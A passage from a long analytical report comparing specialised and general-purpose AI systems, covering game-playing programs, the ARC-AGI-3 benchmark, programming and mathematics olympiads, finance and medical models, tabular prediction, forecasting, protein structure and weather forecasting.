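A reader called ScottMessick added Arimaa, which ScottMessick thought might remain a good test of general AI although it has no hidden information. Its inventor designed it to be easy for people and hard for search programs. Each turn allows up to four steps, which gives a player about 17,000 options. Seven months after ScottMessick's suggestion, the program Sharp won the Arimaa Challenge. It used the same kind of search as Deep Blue, with learned patterns to choose which moves to examine first.

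Christiano was mostly right. Researchers reached at least expert level in every listed game they seriously worked on, and the doubtful cases are games that few have tried. Games therefore look close to technical exhaustion in a weak sense. Specialists could probably build a superhuman program for almost any well-known game, but nobody has enough reason to build them all.

### What specialised programs still get wrong

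A superhuman program can still have serious weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by looking for its mistakes. The program learned to slowly surround a large ring of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo often failed to detect but any professional would have seen. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program without help from a computer during play. Researchers later trained new versions of KataGo to resist such attacks, but new attacks beat those too.

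Go counts as technically exhausted if the test is a match against Lee Sedol, but perhaps not if it is a match against an opponent who has spent months studying the program. The difference also matters outside games. A fraud detector that is better on average than any bank employee may be worth little if criminals can find one pattern it always misses.

Learned programs can also fail at games that people solved long ago. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026) describes a study of Nim, in which the rule about columns of 1s gives the right move in every position. The researchers found that learning patterns was not enough to play Nim well, and suggested adding more abstract representations. The difficulty makes sense, since removing a single stick can turn a won position into a lost one that looks almost the same.

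NetHack has been hard for AI in another way. It is a dungeon game from 1987 with thousands of interacting objects and a new map every time, and death ends the game. In a 2021 competition, no program finished it, and the best programs with hand-written rules scored about three times as high as the best programs that learned to play. That was a rare exception to Sutton's bitter lesson, but it predates language models that could read the game's extensive online guides and plan with them.

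Most of these programs also need far more practice than people do. A professional who played ten games of Go a day for 30 years would reach about 110,000 games, whereas AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. Researchers have reduced the practice needed for simple games. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat typical human scores on a set of Atari video games after two hours of play on each, but it had to learn each game from scratch.

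### General-purpose models at play

A general-purpose model can try a game that nobody trained it for, but until recently it usually played badly. In August 2025 Google's data-science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play against one another, at first in chess and later also in poker and the bluffing game Werewolf. In the final of the first chess tournament, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Both were far weaker than the chess engine Stockfish, and some of the other models lost games because they kept proposing illegal moves. Those models are now several generations old, and a current model can run Stockfish to find a strong move, in which case the narrow system remains useful after the general one arrives.

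Progress at Pokémon has been easier to follow. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue after about 800 hours, with extra software to help it read the map. A person needs about 30 hours. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten the later game Pokémon FireRed, according to a passing mention in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Chess and Pokémon are poor tests of whether a model can cope with something new, because the internet is full of advice about both. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, with games invented by a small studio (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, the first of which is easy, and the later ones combine what the player has learned. The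 designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures. They also tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. This penalises a model that tries everything. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

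Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own logical shorthand and used them to plan.

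The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep notes. A "provider adapter" also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores as of December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
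| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 score of 95% or higher that ARC Prize listed in September depends on the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as a reason to discount the score, and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after publishing the result. The objection is fair if the aim is to rank companies' models under equal conditions, but it is less convincing as an argument against the models' generality, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It lets a model remember its earlier reasoning, as people do without help. OpenAI had already tried preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in this way, which only tripled a low score, so most of the later improvement must have come from the model.

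Systems can also get good results with much less computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available language model. It ran for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. The system tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out.

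Given a simulator and a few days, engineers could build a narrow program that plays any one of these games at a superhuman level. But the test uses games that nobody has seen, so engineers can't build the program in advance. Narrow systems were superhuman in familiar games long before general-purpose models could play at all, but general-purpose models were the first to play unfamiliar ones.

The boundary is less clear in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The previous year's winning entry scored 24.03%, though this year's scored 91.25%. The puzzles are designed to be new, but they have enough in common for a specialised model to learn some of them.

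### What skill at games is evidence of

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, compared chess in AI research to the fruit fly in genetics, which geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. But after Deep Blue's victory, he complained that researchers had treated chess as a sport instead of an experiment. He likened this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced very fast flies and only a little science.

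This description fits Deep Blue fairly well. Its engineers put a lot of effort into special chips and chess knowledge that were no use for anything else. A reader in the 2014 discussion went further and denied that such a program was AI at all, since people had designed its rules, its scoring and its shortcuts. Sublime makes almost the same argument. But whether the program counts as AI matters less than whether building it taught anyone how to do another task, and building Deep Blue mostly didn't.

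François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made a more general argument in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a known task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. The resulting score reveals very little about how the system would do at another task. Very roughly, for a system that has reached a given level of skill, Chollet's measure is

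intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Two equally strong Go programs would therefore get very different scores if one needed 4.9 million practice games and the other 5,000. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice made it very good at Dota 2 but would not have helped it play chess.

Chollet's argument also applies to his own tests. ARC Prize believes that the leading companies had trained their models, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. One clue was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the puzzles' number codes to colours without being told the code. A company could also generate thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, so some of the improvement since March may come from such training. The private games are meant to be hard to prepare for, but so were the earlier puzzles.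 ARC Prize is now working on a fourth test, which it hopes will require models to invent new ideas.

Skill that comes from extensive training can still be useful. A company that wants its letters sorted doesn't care how many examples the program needed, provided they were cheap. Chollet mainly warns against treating success in games as a sign that general AI is near. His argument leaves open how many useful tasks specialised systems could learn through extensive training.

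McCarthy's complaint has held up less well for games after chess, because the methods spread beyond games. In 2017 OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation, a way of learning by trial and error in small, safe steps, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI used it to train its Dota 2 players and then, in 2022, to train language models to follow instructions. Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that a program could learn Atari games and simulated movements from people's judgements about which of two short clips looked better. Developers used the same technique to turn language models into chatbots.

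The reasoning models that followed also learn partly the way AlphaZero did, by attempting problems with checkable answers and repeating whatever worked. This works especially well in mathematics and programming. Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero, joined OpenAI and worked on its first reasoning model, o1. In poker, he had found that giving a program more time to compute before each decision could improve its play more than making the program much larger.

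Games were only one source of these models, and most of the knowledge in language models comes from text. Some game methods didn't work for them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, it tried a tree search like AlphaZero's but abandoned it because there are vastly more ways to continue a piece of text than a game of chess.

Still, game research helped lay a foundation for general AI, as translation research did, so the LessWrong commenter who thought narrow systems would lay none was wrong in both cases. Game research gave developers a way to train models by trial and error, and they applied it to general-purpose models long before they had built superhuman programs for every game. If other narrow work helps in the same way, each success will leave one fewer task for narrow AI and bring general AI a little closer.

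## Experiments that set specialised systems against general ones

Specialised programs beat the world champions at chess and Go years before a language model could reliably play a full game without an illegal move. Outside games, specialised systems have had a smaller head start, and researchers have often compared them directly with general ones. These comparisons are the best available test of DeepMind's 2022 claim that generic models tend to overtake specialised ones.

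Few of the comparisons are fair, because the specialised system and the general one usually differ in size, age and training data as well as in purpose, and any of these differences could explain why one wins. The cleanest design gives a copy of a model extra training in one field, then tests it against the original. But customers mostly want to know whether the specialised copy also beats the best general model on sale, and the two comparisons often give different results.

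### Programming contests

OpenAI came close to answering both in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It took o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, and made a specialised version called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It gave o1-ioi more trial-and-error training on hard programming problems. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

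1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn marks separately, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has generated, and group together those that always give the same outputs.
3. Score each group using a learned estimate of quality and the number of failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

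In the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 programs at random would have earned about 156. A gold medal required roughly 360.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, without the procedure. For each problem, OpenAI sampled about 1,000 answers and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. The submissions scored 395.64 points, enough for gold.

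OpenAI also simulated contests on the programming website Codeforces, which rates contestants much as chess federations do.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, and only 134 of them came from the extra training. The rest came from choosing better among the answers. But o3 was 510 points ahead of the finished specialist. On the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that the stronger contestant wins is

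1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. For d = 510 this is about 95%.

OpenAI did not control for training computation, which was much greater for o3 than for o1. It also did not build a specialised version of o3, which might well have done better still. The experiment therefore supports specialisation when the starting model is the same, and shows that the advantage lasted only until the next general model. o3 sometimes wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of its fast one, a part of the engineers' procedure that it had learned by itself.

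OpenAI did not train a special model for the 2025 olympiad. The Decoder reports that it entered a group of general-purpose models and achieved a gold-medal score, and that the best of them had just reached gold standard in the mathematics olympiad. That September, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems at the world final for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying they had no purpose-built procedure for choosing answers.

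Such procedures still help people who can't use the most capable models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) combines gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with a method much like the one OpenAI had dropped. The method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from each group in turn. The combination reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

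### Mathematics

The same thing happened in mathematics within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and had learned by trial and error much as AlphaZero did. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

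In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were general-purpose models that read the questions in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. The problems differed from the previous year's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Google DeepMind had also given its model extra preparation in mathematics. OpenAI's model is better evidence of generality because the company used it unmodified in the informatics olympiad. The mathematician Daniel Litt has since told Epoch AI that basically every leading model has reached gold on the latest olympiad.

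General models soon moved on from Olympiad problems, which have known answers, to open problems. Dahlgren (2026), in *AI for mathematics*, counted around 50 problems posed by Paul Erdős that people had solved with the help of AI by late March 2026. Researchers had also obtained solutions to an open problem about hypergraphs from three commercially available general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

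These proofs were also cheap. OpenAI used an early version of Astra, its next major general model, to solve ten open problems, and put the total token cost at roughly $2,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October it released 372 more results, from about 4,000 problems it had posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) finds that 63% of these results fully solve their problem and another 27% settle special cases. By a very rough estimate, each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

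OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt (Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026)). A specialised system could have had the advantage of a search method built for proofs, but the results cover most broad areas of mathematics, so a team relying on narrow systems might have needed several.

This is strong evidence of what general models can do, but weaker evidence of what specialised ones can't, because nobody has given a purpose-built prover the same 4,000 problems and budget. AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, also settled nine Erdős problems in 2026 and wrote the proofs in Lean. The companies don't publish how much of their models' training is mathematics. A model that attempts problems in many subjects could still depend on a very large amount of training in mathematics for its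 proofs.

### Finance and medicine

Companies in finance and medicine have specialised in a different way, by training language models on their own field's text. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a mix of general text and 363 billion tokens of news, company filings and earnings transcripts. This was sensible because Bloomberg had decades of text that its rivals lacked.

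According to the review in *InvestPhilBench* (2026), training on financial text raised accuracy on simple tasks, such as judging whether a news story was good or bad for a company, by 15 to 20 percentage points over an early general model. It did not close the gap in complex reasoning. In the benchmark's own pilot, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat smaller finance-trained models on the harder levels.

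Specialised training usually improves a model over the general one it started from. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found gains on most of its datasets. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter finance model improved on general Qwen3 models of the same size and had the highest average score in the comparison. A good specialised model can also save computing power. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter finance model beat a general 70-billion-parameter one at understanding financial acronyms, but the two came from different model families, so training in finance may not explain all of the difference.

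Extra training can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one general and the other with additional medical training. The medical version did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident. The extra training had made it rely too heavily on a few internal components that respond to jargon, without reorganising what it knew. The result covers only one pair of models, but the two are unusually well matched.

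*RealFin* (2026) tested general-purpose and finance-trained models on questions from exams for financial analysts and accountants, some with a necessary piece of information removed. General-purpose models did best overall and finance-trained models did worst. The gap at the top was small, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 89.62% on the altered English questions and DianJin-R1-32B, which has extra training in financial reasoning, scoring 88.28%. *RealFin* did not match the models for size or training, so its results are better evidence about which model to buy than about whether specialisation works.

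Specialised products do better when they include more than a specialised model. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested systems on 220 investment research questions written by experts. An in-house system from the company Samaya scored 56%, while the best general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2% with openly available software around it. Samaya's system also cost less than half as much to run. These results should be treated with caution because Samaya appears to have been involved in the benchmark. *FrontierFinance* attributes much of the difference to the harness, the software around the model that finds documents and manages the work, so part of Samaya's lead might disappear if Claude had an equally good harness.

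Medicine has a longer record of such experiments. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical notes, substantially outperformed much larger general models that researchers had only prompted. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), reviewers who could tell which system had written each answer rated the answers for relevance and supporting evidence. They judged 24% of the answers from OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for doctors, to be both relevant and supported by evidence, compared with 2 to 10% for off-the-shelf language models. ChatRWD, which runs new analyses of patient data, reached 58%.

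Feng, Patel and colleagues fixed that problem in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). They showed 149 doctors pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without saying which system had written each answer. The systems were OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was largest on the quality of its sources.

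The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company emailed the survey to the doctors. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points on questions from an outside test and was also smaller among doctors who didn't have an account. That suggests the tool has a real advantage, but a smaller one than the headline figure. Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage to careful engineering for one group of users and don't think general models are incapable of the job.

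Other researchers have found the opposite. The references in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) include a study titled "General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks" and what looks like a reply, objecting that limited benchmarks constrain such conclusions. The disagreement may be partly about what to measure, since exam questions test whether an answer is correct, and a doctor with a patient waiting also wants to see where it came from.

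### Tables of numbers

Much business data comes in tables. A bank might have a row for each customer, columns for income, age and debts, and a final column recording who repaid a loan. The task is to fill in that last column for new customers. Statisticians and programmers have had good methods for doing this, such as decision trees, for decades.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave such tables to Claude Opus 4.6 as text and did not let it run code. They first checked whether Claude had memorised the data by hiding every row of one category and asking about those rows. A system relying only on the table it was given would always be wrong. Claude recovered the hidden categories of two famous datasets almost perfectly, so it must have seen those datasets before. The researchers left out such datasets wherever memorisation could be mistaken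 for skill.

On the 11 datasets that remained, Claude scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the result of always guessing the most common category and 1 is the result of the best of eight simple classical methods. The main problem was the number of columns. Claude was the only method that got worse as columns were added, and with 16 or more it usually did no better than guessing. It could read the columns, because it found and copied the answer when the researchers put it in one of 60, but it couldn't combine many of them.

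General models perform better than specialised ones when there are very few examples to learn from. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, explains that a language model can use information about the world from its earlier training. For example, it can infer that heavy debts make a borrower riskier without being given a thousand loans to learn from. Decision trees perform better once there are more examples, and they cost much less to run.

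Specialised systems therefore clearly win on tables, but they are themselves becoming more general. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model entirely on artificial tables. The model can make predictions on a table it has never seen without retraining, and it beat carefully tuned pipelines across 51 real datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026), which presents a rival model of the same type, reports the best trade-off between accuracy and total computing time on that benchmark. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that models of this type do well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while older methods still lead on larger tables and on data that fall into groups.

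A bank that once needed separate programs for loans and fraud can now use one model for both. That model is still narrow by the definition used here, because it only fills in tables. But it can replace programs built for a single table, just as general-purpose models can replace single-purpose ones.

### Forecasting

Until recently, specialised systems also clearly outperformed general ones at forecasting. Rezaee describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language models from three forecasting systems built on them. Across 13 datasets, the simplified versions did better in most comparisons, and some needed only a thousandth of the computing time. Shuffling the order of the input barely changed the original systems' forecasts, which is a serious flaw in systems that are supposed to understand time.

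Newer general models do much better without any adaptation. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks to create 37,665 tasks. Each task gives a history in which somebody changes certain conditions, such as the demand on a water network, and the forecaster must predict the effect of another change. The new change may repeat an earlier one or go beyond anything in the history. None of the forecasters had been trained on these particular networks.

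"Skill" is the percentage by which a system reduces the error of a naive forecast that simply repeats the last value.

| System | Kind | Overall skill | Repeated changes | New changes | Seconds per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | general | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% | 355 |
| TS-ICL | forecasting only | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% | 0.08 |
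| XGBoost, untuned | fitted to each task | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% | 0.07 |

The best specialised forecaster, t0-gamma, had an overall skill of 64.5%. It outperformed Claude only on the hardest tasks, in which five conditions changed at once to new values. On those tasks, t0-gamma scored 27% and Claude scored 19%.

General models did win here on data that contain almost no language, but the tasks are partly artificial because the researchers decided how each condition affected the result. Specialised models that engineers have tuned for one job may also be stronger than the ones in the table. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which pretrained forecasters compete with finely tuned models but don't beat them. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports a better result for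 pretrained forecasters, three of which had lower errors on one set of 97 tasks than every statistical or neural model listed.

The general models are far slower than the specialised ones. Suppose a supermarket chain forecasts sales of 100,000 products every night. At 0.043 seconds each, t0-gamma would finish in about 72 minutes. Claude, at four and a half minutes each, would need more than 300 days, so the chain would have to run over 300 copies around the clock to keep up. A few extra points of skill would rarely justify that. Claude's slowness would not matter for a single decision, such as whether to build a new reservoir.

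Specialised forecasters also can't do most of the tasks that accompany forecasting. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI understands industrial machines, found that the two it tried could attempt only 14% of its question types. The rest required abilities that no current forecasting model has.

### Proteins and robots

Specialised systems such as AlphaFold still have no general rival in predicting the shapes of proteins. Rezaee finds that language models can describe protein structure but finds no evidence that they can compute it. Even researchers who trained models on protein sequences, which resemble text, had to add information about structure. One such model, SaProt, has extra symbols in its vocabulary for the protein's local shape. Rezaee concludes that specialisation tends to move to a different part of the system instead of disappearing. These are one reviewer's judgements,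 since Rezaee selected the papers alone and did not pool their results statistically. Some of the studies are also worth repeating because general models have improved quickly since they were done.

In robot control, it is less clear whether specialised or general systems do better. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a large group of robotics laboratories pooled their data for the Open X-Embodiment project and trained single models to control many kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, the smaller shared model succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratory's own method. Where there was plenty of data, the smaller model did no better than one trained for that robot alone, but a much larger shared model, built on a general model of images and text, did better. The largest models could choose only about one to three actions a second, which is too slow to catch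 a falling cup. Developers have since built robot models on newer general models, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini Robotics, so the 2023 results don't show which approach works better now.

General models won on programming, mathematics and finance exams, where the work consists of language and reasoning, and lost on tables and proteins, where the data are of a special kind. Forecasting and doctors' questions don't fit this pattern. In forecasting, the general models were more accurate but slower, and a specialised tool won on doctors' questions even though that work is almost entirely language. The amount of data seems to matter about as much as the kind. A specialist needs many examples of its own task, and without them it has to rely on knowledge from elsewhere, which a general model has more of.

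### When a general model uses specialised tools

Most of these experiments made specialised and general systems compete, but users can combine them. Claude did badly on tables because it could not run code. With code, it could write a short program that trains a decision tree and returns the classical method's answer. Rezaee calls this orchestration rather than replacement, because the language model directs the work but a specialised method still does the calculation.

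Such combinations often do very well. Kong and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash design new columns for their table model, for example by combining two existing ones. The combination was one of the top two on their benchmark, ahead of the table model alone. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that adjust a specialised model's forecasts for business use. The supermarket could use t0-gamma to forecast all 100,000 products, and a general model to adjust the forecasts for the 50 affected by a strike at the port.

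One way to divide the credit between specialised and general parts is to remove each part and measure how much performance falls. Tan and colleagues removed the language models from three forecasting systems and found that performance did not fall, so the credit belonged to the specialised parts. TabFM, the table model, would still beat the tuned pipelines without Gemini, so most of the credit there also belongs to it. In mathematics, most of the credit belongs to the general model, because it produces the proofs and Lean can only check them.

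The answer to the title question also depends on who built the tool. AlphaFold existed before any general model could run it, so predicting a protein's shape remains a use of narrow AI whether a biologist or a chatbot starts the program. A decision tree that Claude writes for one bank is also narrow, but it exists only because a general-purpose model wrote it, so its task can't count as one that narrow systems took over first.

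Tools of this second kind could greatly increase the number of narrow systems. The insurance company's letter sorter cost $27,000 more to build than a general model cost to adapt, and it saved 0.9 cents per letter, so the company had to sort 3 million letters to recover the difference. If a general model could build the sorter and reduce that difference to $300, about 33,000 letters would be enough. Many small companies receive that many letters but could not have justified building the original sorter.

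## Four specialised applications followed from laboratory to use

Tests can show that a specialised system is good at its task, but not how long people take to adopt it or how much work is left for it afterwards. Four applications have histories long enough to help answer both questions: predicting protein shapes, forecasting the weather, reading medical scans and driving cars. In each, a specialised system has matched or beaten experts by at least one reasonable measure. Biologists around the world were using the protein system within a year, but California still bars the best-known driverless cars from its freeways 17 years after Google started developing them.

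### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. They have to produce enough of the protein, purify it and often grow crystals of it, and any of these steps can fail. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that laboratories had found structures for only 35% of human proteins, and many of those structures covered only a fragment of the chain.

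Researchers first tried to calculate a protein's shape from physics, but this took too much computing power even for medium-sized proteins, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* explains. Evolutionary data was a better guide, because if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare the same protein in thousands of species and guess which parts of the chain touch. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun turning to such methods by about 2010, and machine learning later extracted much more information from the same data.

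*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes the two main parts of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The first works out which amino acids are close together and how they are related by evolution. The second uses this information to place them in three dimensions. The program then refines its result by feeding it back in as input three times.

AlphaFold 2 showed what it could do in 2020 at CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers give each team the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have not yet published. They score the predictions with

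GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, and the other terms are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 70%, 86%, 96% and 100% would score 88. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 also averaged 88 across 96 targets. Its typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

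*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 standard deviations above the typical entry in the contest, while the runner-up averaged 1.00. Nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as structures determined in the laboratory. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to judge the contest, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

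DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021, about eight months after the results. A year later it held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all the proteins scientists had catalogued. Adoption was quick because looking up a structure costs nothing and needs no approval. A wrong prediction might waste an experiment, but it won't injure anyone, and AlphaFold marks the low-confidence parts of each structure.

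Biologists want to know more than the shape of a single protein. Proteins work by attaching to one another, to DNA and to small molecules, and many change shape as they do so. AlphaFold 2 usually returns just one shape. In 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, but it too mostly produces static shapes. Drug designers also need to know how tightly a molecule binds, whether it reaches the right tissue and whether it is poisonous, and they still have to test it on people, which takes years.

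In response to AlphaFold, the contest organisers added RNA structures and proteins bound to small molecules in 2022, and programs did much worse on these than on single proteins. Little is left to improve in predicting the shape of an ordinary single protein, although programs can still fail on proteins with few known relatives. But solving that task gave specialised systems several harder ones to work on.

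### Weather forecasts

A traditional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and water move between them. The leading system of this kind belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services across Europe.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned from about 40 years of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the present and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in less than a minute on one chip. In November 2023 DeepMind reported that GraphCast had beaten ECMWF's main forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length.

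GraphCast and similar models typically produced overly smooth forecasts that lacked small-scale detail, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. This comes from training a model to minimise its squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 100 km/h in the town it hits and 20 km/h in the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 60 km/h in both towns, even though neither town will have winds of that speed.

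The solution is to produce many forecasts, called an ensemble, some with the storm in one town and some with it in the other. DeepMind's GenCast produces such ensembles, and DeepMind reported in December 2024 that they beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 comparisons.

ECMWF had meanwhile built its own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It began issuing single forecasts from the system in February 2025, about 15 months after DeepMind published GraphCast, and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a gain of about one day over the physics model, so a six-day forecast is roughly as good as a five-day forecast used to be. ECMWF found that the AI ensemble was up to 20% better than the physics ensemble on measures such as surface temperature, although it uses 31 km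 grid squares and the physics ensemble uses 9 km ones.

AIFS also has weaknesses. *AIFS* (2024) found that the first version was worse than the physics model one day ahead. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reported that an early ensemble could be worse above about 16 km, and that its rain forecasts were worse after roughly eight days. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two systems with measurements from weather stations instead of grid averages. The physics forecasts were better in every region and at every forecast length before statistical correction, but AIFS was better in the tropics after it. Station results matter because a farmer needs the temperature in her own field, and a 31 km grid square may contain both a valley and a mountain.

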